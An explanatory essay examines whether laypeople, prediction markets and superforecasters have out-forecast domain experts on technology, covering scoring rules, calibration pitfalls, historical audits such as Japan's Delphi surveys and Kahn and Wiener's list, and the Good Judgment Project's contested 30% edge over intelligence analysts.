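# When laypeople or markets have beaten domain experts on technology forecasts

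## What counts as beating the experts, and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines will be able to do, by when, and how widely people will use them. Governments, investors and companies usually ask domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the relevant field, for these forecasts. Two research projects cast doubt on this practice. Between 1987 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from various kinds of specialists, all of whom did worse than simple formulas, as Kokotajlo (2019) recounts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Then, from 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a tournament with hundreds of questions about world affairs, and a team built on thousands of online volunteers won. Neither project was mainly about technology, so whether outsiders also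 do well there is a separate question. The answer depends partly on who counts as an expert and how forecasts are scored.

### Who is forecasting

"Expert" is the loosest of the labels. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it for four groups in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey it began in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. An academic computer scientist knows the published methods, while an economist may know little about them but a good deal about how slowly firms adopt new technology. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. These insiders may have seen unpublished results, but they may also gain if other people believe in rapid progress.

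Specialists from nearby fields are harder to classify as experts or laypeople. Tetlock's early study included a group he called "dilettantes", who held doctorates but were answering questions outside their own area. Many readers remember them as gifted amateurs. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), notes that Tetlock's book defines the word only in its last appendix. People often cite the dilettantes' results as evidence that generalists match experts, although the comparison was between experts and other experts.

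Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournament, and each year they gave the name to the most accurate 2% of their volunteers. Good Judgment Inc, a company that grew out of the project, now certifies others. By Kokotajlo's account, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their rank the following year, compared with about 2% expected by chance, so the label reflects more than luck. But most of the questions they answered closed in under a year, so it is an assumption that the skill carries over to forecasts of technology ten or twenty years out.

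In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of 30%. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus pools volunteers' probabilities without any trading. Both are open to experts as well as everyone else, so a market that beats a panel of experts may do so because other experts trade in it. Laypeople, or the general public, are people a pollster samples without regard to expertise or forecasting record. LEAP's public sample may not fully fit this definition, because its 1,400 members are largely engaged participants from earlier studies. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population.

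### The trouble with famous mistakes

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the atom for power was "talking moonshine". The remark soon reached New Zealand, where the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) carried a short version on 13 September. Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, and people have cited Rutherford's remark ever since as proof that experts cannot foresee developments in their own field.

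Rutherford's remark is weak evidence that laypeople can out-forecast experts. He was discussing reactions set off by the proton beam of a new accelerator, and *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, points out that this method was, and still is, hopeless as a way of producing energy. The post also reports the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might do better and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Jenkin's view is hard to test, but if it is right, the remark was never an honest forecast. Nobody can score the remark either, because Rutherford gave no probability or date. Leo Szilard, who conceived of a neutron chain reaction soon afterwards, was himself a physicist, so this was a case of one expert outdoing another.

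Such stories are also a biased sample, because people rarely retell the dismissals that proved right. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had dismissed a hundred proposed inventions, correctly giving each a 5% chance. About five would have arrived anyway, and a later author could fill a chapter with them, since the other ninety-five would have left no anecdotes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in forecasting questions written after the event. Researchers base these questions on news reports, which seldom mention when something fails to happen, as expected.

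Outsiders' successes need the same suspicion. Among thousands of amateurs, someone will have predicted any given event, and contests encourage bold guesses. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted adjusting the answers to maximise the chance of coming first, even though this made each one somewhat less accurate.

### What a fair comparison needs

Instead of collecting anecdotes, researchers can run a tournament in which everybody answers the same questions, fixed in advance. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, call such tournaments "level-playing-field competitions", though making them fair takes some care. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is an example for AI.

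A fair comparison requires that both groups answer the same question and that the question be reported as the forecasters understood it. LEAP's first report gave a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that the survey had actually asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A forecaster could be nearly certain that this share would be 23%, so the figure is not the probability of rapid progress. The institute behind LEAP corrected the wording, but anyone who had compared the original figure with a market price would have been comparing two different quantities.

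The rule for resolving a question can affect a forecast more than the technology does. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One LEAP question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Under the question's rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute has to accept the solution, and it waits at least two years after publication. Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2%, because even a proof published in 2026 would come too late to count. Someone with the same view of AI who hadn't read the rules might have given a much higher number.

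The forecasters being compared also need to have the same information and to answer at the same time. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either the experts or the superforecasters, and suspected that some of them had not seen a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that had strongly influenced him. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and May 2026. Comparing an expert survey from the start of that period with a market price from the end would make the experts look slow only because they had answered first.

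Finally, a crowd's forecast should be compared with the pooled forecast of a group of experts, because averaging improves accuracy whoever is in the group. If five people give an event chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and it happens, their squared errors average 0.51 (lower is better), while their average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49. The difference is exactly the variance of the five forecasts, which is never negative, so the average forecast can't score worse than the forecasters do on average. A panel's pooled forecast will therefore tend to beat a lone professor's even if the panel's members know no more than the professor does.

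The method of pooling forecasts also affects the score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives results for superforecasters and the public on one set of questions, each answered by about eight superforecasters and 49 members of the public. Using the median forecast on every question, the public's squared error was 0.1450 and the superforecasters' was 0.1110. Using the mean, the figures were 0.1586 and 0.1123, which widens the gap by more than a third. Pooling also matters for the best-known claim in the field, that generalists beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. technicalities and colleagues found that this claim compared a thinly traded market of analysts with a pool of volunteers' forecasts that the researchers had weighted and sharpened by formula. The formula probably accounts for some of the margin.

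### The Brier score and the log score

Two scoring rules are used most often. Let p be the probability a forecaster gives an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above 0, and closer to 0 is better. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. They also warn that many authors flip the sign of the log score.

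Brier scores are reported on two different scales. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score for weather forecasts, adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", giving a scale from 0 to 2. Much of the literature on the Good Judgment Project does the same. For yes-or-no questions, halving those scores converts them to the 0 to 1 scale used here.

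Now take two forecasters, one who gives an event 10% and one who gives it 25%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | −1.39 | −0.29 |

If the event happens, the second forecaster wins under either rule, and if it does not, the first one does. That leaves open who had the better forecast. Write q for the true chance of the event. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is then

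q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same for everybody, so the forecast closer to q has the better expected score. The 25% forecast is therefore better than the 10% forecast only if the true chance is above 17.5%, the midpoint between them. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting a belief, because the expression is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and the log score has it too.

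One event is not enough to determine q, the true chance. Suppose q is 25%, so the second forecaster is exactly right. On a single question, this forecaster still loses whenever the event does not happen, which is three times out of four. Over twenty independent questions of the same kind, the same forecaster finishes behind about 23% of the time, and over a hundred, about 4%.

The two rules can also disagree. Under the log score the break-even point in the example is 16.6%, so if the true chance were 17%, the log score would favour the 25% forecast and the Brier score the 10% one. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreement is unavoidable, since proper rules all put a perfect forecaster first but may rank imperfect ones differently, however much data comes in. The rules differ most on confident errors. When an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse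 than the 0.81 for a forecast of 10%, but its log score is twice as bad, at −4.6 instead of −2.3. A forecast of zero gets a log score of minus infinity, which is the risk experts run when they call a technology impossible.

### Calibration and baselines

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

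A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with a hundred cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This observer looks poorly calibrated, because 20% of the candidates given a 10% chance won, but still gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

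A score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Answering 50% to everything gives a Brier score of 0.25. Always giving the correct long-run frequency b scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A group that scores 0.05 on such events has therefore shown no skill, while 0.15 would be impressive on questions where both outcomes are equally likely. In Tetlock's early study, extending the existing trend beat every group of people, so when a study compares only experts and laypeople, the winner may still be less accurate than a simple trend line.

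Average scores are not comparable when forecasters answer different questions, because easy questions yield better scores. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and Lawsen calculate that someone who wants to protect an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%. Even if they know that chance exactly, answering would be expected to worsen their average. An expert who answers hard questions can therefore look worse than an amateur who avoids them. The organiser's choice of questions can also distort scores. If the organiser picks questions so that their true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, forecasters who know the ordinary odds but not how the questions were chosen can score worse than someone who always answers 50%, according to a calculation in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026).

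### Questions that share a cause

The figures of 23% and 4% above assume that questions are independent, which technology questions rarely are. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) considers questions that come in blocks, where every question in a block has the same outcome. A hundred questions in blocks of five carry only as much information as 20 independent questions, so the perfect forecaster's risk of finishing behind rises from 4% back to 23%.

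Statistical tests often ignore correlations between questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), a running comparison of AI systems and people as forecasters, scores each pair of forecasters question by question. This improves precision by canceling out differences in how hard the questions are, but the tests still treat the questions as independent. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that its tests may therefore overstate confidence in the results. It says the variety of topics should limit the problem, but a set of questions about AI alone lacks that variety.

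Adding more questions does not always make the best forecaster more likely to win. In another example from Frongillo and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether every event in a set will have a 25% chance or a 75% chance, and the events then happen or fail to happen independently. Before the toss, the correct forecast for each event is 50%. If a forecaster who says 50% competes against one who says 25% throughout and another who says 75%, one of those two rivals is almost certain to win over a long list of events, and a longer list makes this more certain.

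AI forecasts are much like this. LEAP's questions cover mathematics, electricity use, investment and hours of work, and if AI moves faster than most people expect, the answers to nearly all of them will be higher than expected. The more bullish group would then win on almost every question because it was right about one thing, the pace of AI.

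## Old technology predictions checked decades later

Anecdotes like Rutherford's leave out the predictions that nobody remembers. George Wise (1976) avoided this problem in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* by checking every one of a large set of predictions Americans had made about future technology and its effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so.

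Wise found that forecasters' accuracy was "at best weakly related" to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. On that finding, an electrical engineer predicting the future of electricity would have been no more accurate than an engineer from another field, and at most slightly more accurate than a journalist. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. Predictions about a technology's effects came true significantly less often than predictions about the technology itself.

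This is a rough tie between experts and laypeople. The forecasters chose their own subjects, so the experts may have attempted harder questions. The laypeople whose predictions survive from 1890 also don't represent the general public, since somebody must have thought their views worth recording. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reported a result more favorable to experts, who were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. But that result compares experts with quantitative methods, not with laypeople.

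### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. The list runs from lasers to human hibernation, so nobody could have been a domain expert on more than a fraction of it. After the century ended, a panel judged the list for Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely.

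In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed this audit for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds independently marked each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45% of the forecasts had an average mark of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the four best-rated forecasts, and hibernation lasting months was among the four worst. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, so a different panel could easily have produced a noticeably different percentage. They agreed most about plain statements, such as satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

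About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field, a gap too large to attribute to the judges. Albright's explanation is that computers had already been getting more capable and cheaper for years by 1967, and that falling costs brought in more users and inventors, who kept the trend going. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not tell why from their data.

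Extending trends would not have worked everywhere. The economist John Kay, looking at the same list, argued that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred. Electronics was the one large field where such a projection would have been too low. In these audits, the subject of a prediction mattered much more than the forecaster's expertise did in Wise's findings.

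Kahn and Wiener's confidence is harder to defend than their hit rate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser resolves this using a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which allows odds of up to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. They must therefore have thought everything on the main list was more than 83% likely.

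Suppose they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 came true. Their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. In computing, where 80% came true, the same 90% forecasts would have scored 0.17, close to 0.16, the best score possible when every item gets the same probability. Muehlhauser cautions that in the book they deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. He also notes that nobody in 1967 asked specialists to rate the same 100 items, so specialists might have done better or worse.

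### How a Delphi study works

A few years earlier, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, had questioned specialists systematically using the Delphi method. Experts answer a series of questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers after each round, and may then revise their own. Because the experts never meet, a persuasive speaker can't sway the group and nobody has to defend a position taken in public.

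Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the 82 worked at RAND itself. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each went through four rounds about two months apart, with some 15 replies per round. The science panel's rounds went like this:

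1. Members listed breakthroughs that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer boiled the replies down to 49 items.
2. For each item, members spread their probability over a series of time periods. From these answers Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought the chance had reached 50%. They then took the median year and the range covering the middle half of the group.
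3. On ten items the group roughly agreed, and members had only to object if they strongly differed. Gordon and Helmer put 17 of the others to the panel again, reworded some of them, and asked people with unusually early or late dates for their reasons.
4. Members saw the majority's view of the unsettled items beside the minority's reasons, and gave their dates a last time.

The median forecast for the chemical correction of hereditary defects moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010. The median for drugs that change personality fell from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. But Gordon and Helmer had rewritten that question, and the panel's membership had changed a little, so it is impossible to say how much of the 67-year shift came from learning.

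Forecasters can converge on an answer without making it more accurate. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, also published by RAND, Dalkey reports that answers usually converge, mostly between the first two rounds, and that where researchers can check accuracy, it improves over the rounds. But they could not check a predicted date decades away while the study was running.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's later review of the forecasts, picks out successes and failures but gives no overall score. The successes include artificial organs, automatic translation and oral contraceptives, though the last was an easy prediction because US regulators had approved the pill in 1960. Gordon and Helmer's own summary contains clear failures. They predicted a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and fusion power and the availability of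 general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000.

The space specialists had agreed closely about the next fifteen years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable the specialists expected to keep. Inside knowledge of the plans was useful as long as governments kept funding them, but rocket engineers had no special advantage in predicting that political decision.

The panel would have forecast population more accurately if it had leaned towards the trend line. Its median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. It expected about 8 billion in 2100, and Bauman points out that the world had nearly reached that level by 2020. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that a simple extrapolation of past growth gave figures above the whole middle range of the panel's answers.

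A Delphi forecast made in 1969 was also too optimistic. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked its contributors to review their predictions. Many of them had become disillusioned with the whole project.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has run a Delphi survey of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. Each survey asks experts, in two rounds, to predict when several hundred specific developments will happen over about the next thirty years. The 1992 survey had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels later sorted the topics from the first five surveys into fully realised, partly realised and not realised, and judged about 70% to be at least partly realised.

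That looks much better than Kahn and Wiener's 45%, but most of the successes were partial. The Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, gives the position about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
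| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect changes in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting by Japan's experts. The share of topics that respondents expected fairly soon dropped from 24% in the first survey to 2% in the fifth, so the later surveys contained fewer easy ones. The later surveys also included more questions about the spread of a technology through society, which is difficult to judge and tends to be rated "partly".

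The figure for 1971 may also overstate the forecasters' accuracy. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* (1992) by NISTEP, the government institute that took over the surveys, reports that 64% of the topics were at least partly realised. But the judges assessed only 530 of the 644 topics. The institute describes these as the topics expected before 1991, plus later ones that had already come about. Including later topics only if they had come about raises the success rate.

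A bigger problem is that the experts were asked when each development would happen, and none of these percentages measures whether they got the timing right. Yokoo explains that the audit did not compare expected with actual years, because the actual year is often hard to pin down. A development forecast for 1987 that arrived in 2008 therefore counts as a success. The 70% is a better measure of whether the organisers listed feasible developments than of the respondents' foresight. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), done under contract to NISTEP, again found about 70% at least partly realised, among 1,596 topics from the 1990s and 2001. The institute's staff looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, sent unclear cases to a network of experts, and had people with experience of the forecasting surveys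 confirm the results, so experts were largely judging other experts' work.

The experts' dates were too late for some topics and too early for others. In the sixth survey, they expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned that way, in February 1997, soon after the experts had answered. In the 1971 survey, experts had expected a similar technique in laboratory animals in 2000, so the later forecast was less accurate despite a quarter of a century of extra knowledge. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide the opinions of the few who foresee a development. Experts were too optimistic about preventing cancer metastasis. In 1977 they expected a treatment by 1993, in 1987 by 2002 or 2005 (the topic appeared in two fields), and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, around 2010, they expected a drug to be developed in 2023.

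The 1992 survey also erred in both directions. Its respondents expected the complete sequence of human DNA in 2010, but the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, apart from gaps that took until 2022 to close. They also expected several days' warning of major earthquakes by 2010 and a permanently crewed observation base on the Moon by 2015, and neither arrived. This fits Fye and colleagues' finding that forecasts overestimate the waiting time about as often as they underestimate it.

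Specialists in biology may have consistently predicted advances too late. In 1992 they expected 46 of the life-science topics to come after 2010, but by the end of 2009 the judges counted 29 of those as at least partly realised. In energy and in space, only one or two of the long-range topics had arrived early. But the judges were lenient. Yokoo lists thirteen topics that came more than five years ahead of schedule, all only partly realised, including a combined human effort to help balance the Earth's heat budget.

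Kondo and Hiromatsu's *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* (1997) examined the 1992 survey, whose respondents included people with less knowledge of the relevant field, and concluded that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results. That is some evidence against Wise. However, respondents had expected about 80% of the topics to be realised between 2001 and 2010, so in 1997 hardly anyone could have known which forecasts were right.

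Realisation rates miss some of the most important errors because they cover only the topics that a survey included. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the whole series for topics that mention AI. They found 13 in the 1987 survey and 14 in 1992, then 10, 5 and 1 in the next three surveys, and none in 2010. The breakthrough in image recognition with neural networks came in 2012. The count recovered to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. These counts follow the booms in AI research, and the organisers seem to have lost interest just before the largest one, although a keyword search will miss topics phrased in other words.

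### Futurists, and dates for human-level AI

Futurists make predictions in many fields but usually have professional standing in few of them. The programmer Dan Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them for their hits or misses. All of them had poor records. Where their predictions were definite enough to score, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kaku, a physicist, had written that his predictions would be better than other people's because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists.

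Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis explains this as 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu graded the list on Wikipedia that Diamandis's article cited, so the two percentages may not cover exactly the same predictions. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a percentage means little without knowing how strictly the grader read the wording.

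One of Kurzweil's predictions clearly failed. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and would be growing by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu gives the actual rate at the time as 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it did not rise sharply afterward.

Kurzweil relied heavily on trends in computing, the field where Albright found forecasts most accurate. Luu thinks he went wrong by assuming that growth would itself speed up, and by extending that assumption to medicine and the economy. By contrast, Luu recalls, chip engineers widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in computer performance, and lecturers were already discussing this with undergraduates.

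The people Luu rates more highly mostly had deep knowledge of their subject. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and Luu credits Microsoft's old leadership with uncanny overall vision, though its predictions had no clear dates to score. This part of the exercise is weaker because Luu acknowledges choosing these people from memory for their good records. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. This is a sensible way to win bets, but the scores don't show that Caplan is twice as good as Yegge at forecasting software.

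Fame also distorts the sample. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree found about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right. Wells was a novelist, but his success is weak evidence that outsiders forecast well. Readers still know the book partly because so much of it came true, and nobody has checked the predictions of the many forgotten writers who were also describing the twentieth century in 1901.

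*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) used a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to compare experts with non-experts. The experts disagreed widely, and as a group their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Japan's experts repeatedly predicted a treatment for metastasis about that far ahead.

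Armstrong and Sotala's comparison gives a reason to distrust the experts' dates, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because a forecast of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 points to 2027–2037. The database also includes only people who chose to name a date in public, and researchers who thought the question hopeless, or the answer a century away, had less reason to do so. Later surveys of AI researchers reduce this problem by asking everyone on a list the same question, including people who would never have volunteered a date.

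## Generalist forecasters against specialists in intelligence, medicine and energy

The belief that amateurs forecast better than experts rests largely on two projects led by Philip Tetlock. People slightly misremember the results of both. They recall his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, as showing that experts predict no better than chance, and the Good Judgment Project as beating intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

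### Tetlock's political experts

The book draws on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes the typical participant as having a doctorate and 12 years of experience. Most questions offered three possible outcomes. For example, an expert might divide ten points among economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

Tetlock's experts barely beat an imaginary chimpanzee that gives each outcome a one-third chance. They were more confident on questions in their own specialty but did no better on them. They also lost to simple trend lines, and by much more to statistical models. But they clearly beat a group closer to laypeople, Berkeley undergraduates, whose performance Collins calls "truly woeful". This was the book's only comparison between experts and people without expertise.

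The chimpanzee baseline, which stood for random guessing, was also harder to beat than it sounds. Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had chosen hard questions and offered only sensible answers. If one of the three options had been growth of a million per cent, the experts would have ruled it out, while random guessing would have given it a one-in-three chance. The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no public winners and losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part.

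Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called those who relied on one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many sources "foxes", and the foxes were more accurate. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. But when the forecasts within each group were averaged, the hedgehogs were about as accurate as the foxes, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. Thinking style therefore matters less to anyone who can consult a whole panel.

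Tetlock has since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. As part of the same project, he had also asked small groups some long-range questions in 1988 and 1997 that he could not score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results over 5, 10 and 25 years. On which countries would become declared nuclear powers, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057 (lower is better). On which borders would change, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain.

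The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came mostly from distinguishing countries likely to acquire them from unlikely ones, as both groups were well calibrated. This part of Tetlock's work is the closest to technology forecasting, since a country's progress towards a bomb depends partly on reactors and enrichment plants that a specialist knows how to assess. But there were only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became nuclear powers. The scale was also crude, since forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

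### What the Good Judgment Project beat

In the IARPA tournament, research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as the price of oil or clashes in the East China Sea. Over the first two years, the Good Judgment Project's best method beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The control group was made up of ordinary, untrained volunteers who worked alone, so these margins don't measure performance against domain experts.

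Tetlock and colleagues attribute the win to several causes. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the advantage over other teams. Training in probability added about 10% over no training, and working in teams or markets added about another 10% over working alone. The largest gain, 35% over plain averaging, came from the statistical method used to combine the forecasts.

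That method gave some forecasters more weight than others, then moved the weighted average further from 50%. If the average is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. This helps when forecasters hold different evidence, because each is more cautious than someone with all of it would be. If the event happens, the adjustment improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.024. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.71, so the method works only when the crowd is too cautious.

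### The source of the 30% claim

The claim that forecasters beat intelligence analysts first appeared in a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. In April 2014, New Hampshire Public Radio carried a story about a superforecaster who usually just did a Google search, and whose team was "reportedly 30 percent better" than intelligence officers with classified information. The figure then spread widely, usually without the word "reportedly".

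Later writers traced the claim in Ignatius's column to an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, but the dates don't fit. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, point out that Goldstein used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and that fewer than 20% of them had closed when the column appeared. Ignatius may have seen results from the previous year, but nobody has published the data behind his claim. Goldstein's paper is the only comparison outsiders can examine.

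On one side of that comparison was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified government network from 2010 to 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts there, trading in points instead of money. On the other side were thousands of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, including a few dozen superforecasters. Goldstein combined their forecasts in several ways and got very different results:

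| Good Judgment Project forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted and sharpened combination | 34.7% better |
| The volunteers' own prediction market | About the same |
| Average forecaster | Notably worse |

People quote the first row. Goldstein picked the winning formula after seeing the results, though Goldstein and colleagues note that several others came within 2% of it. The second row is the fairest because both groups were trading in markets. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the consultancy behind that review, put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

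No row shows the superforecasters separately. Good Judgment ran a market for superforecasters only, but not until the following year. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that it was about as accurate as the best formula, but acknowledge that no data directly compare it with the analysts' market. No one knows how the analysts would have scored if a similar formula had combined their forecasts.

It is also unclear whether the analysts' market measured expertise. Analysts chose which questions to answer, and Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, suggested that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble as a break from their usual work. The market was not a strong one either. Tetlock said in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* that the intelligence agencies do not allow deep, liquid markets with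 serious prizes, and that most economists would not consider the analysts' market a robust test.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested analysts' ordinary written work by taking 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posting the same questions on the classified market. The reports gave likelihoods in words, so five other analysts translated them into probabilities. The market was more accurate. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the translators' own forecasts may have influenced their readings. Depending on the translator, the reports' Brier score ranged from 0.145, which is good, to 0.362, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The reports also scored better when the translator was a better forecaster, with a correlation of 0.98.

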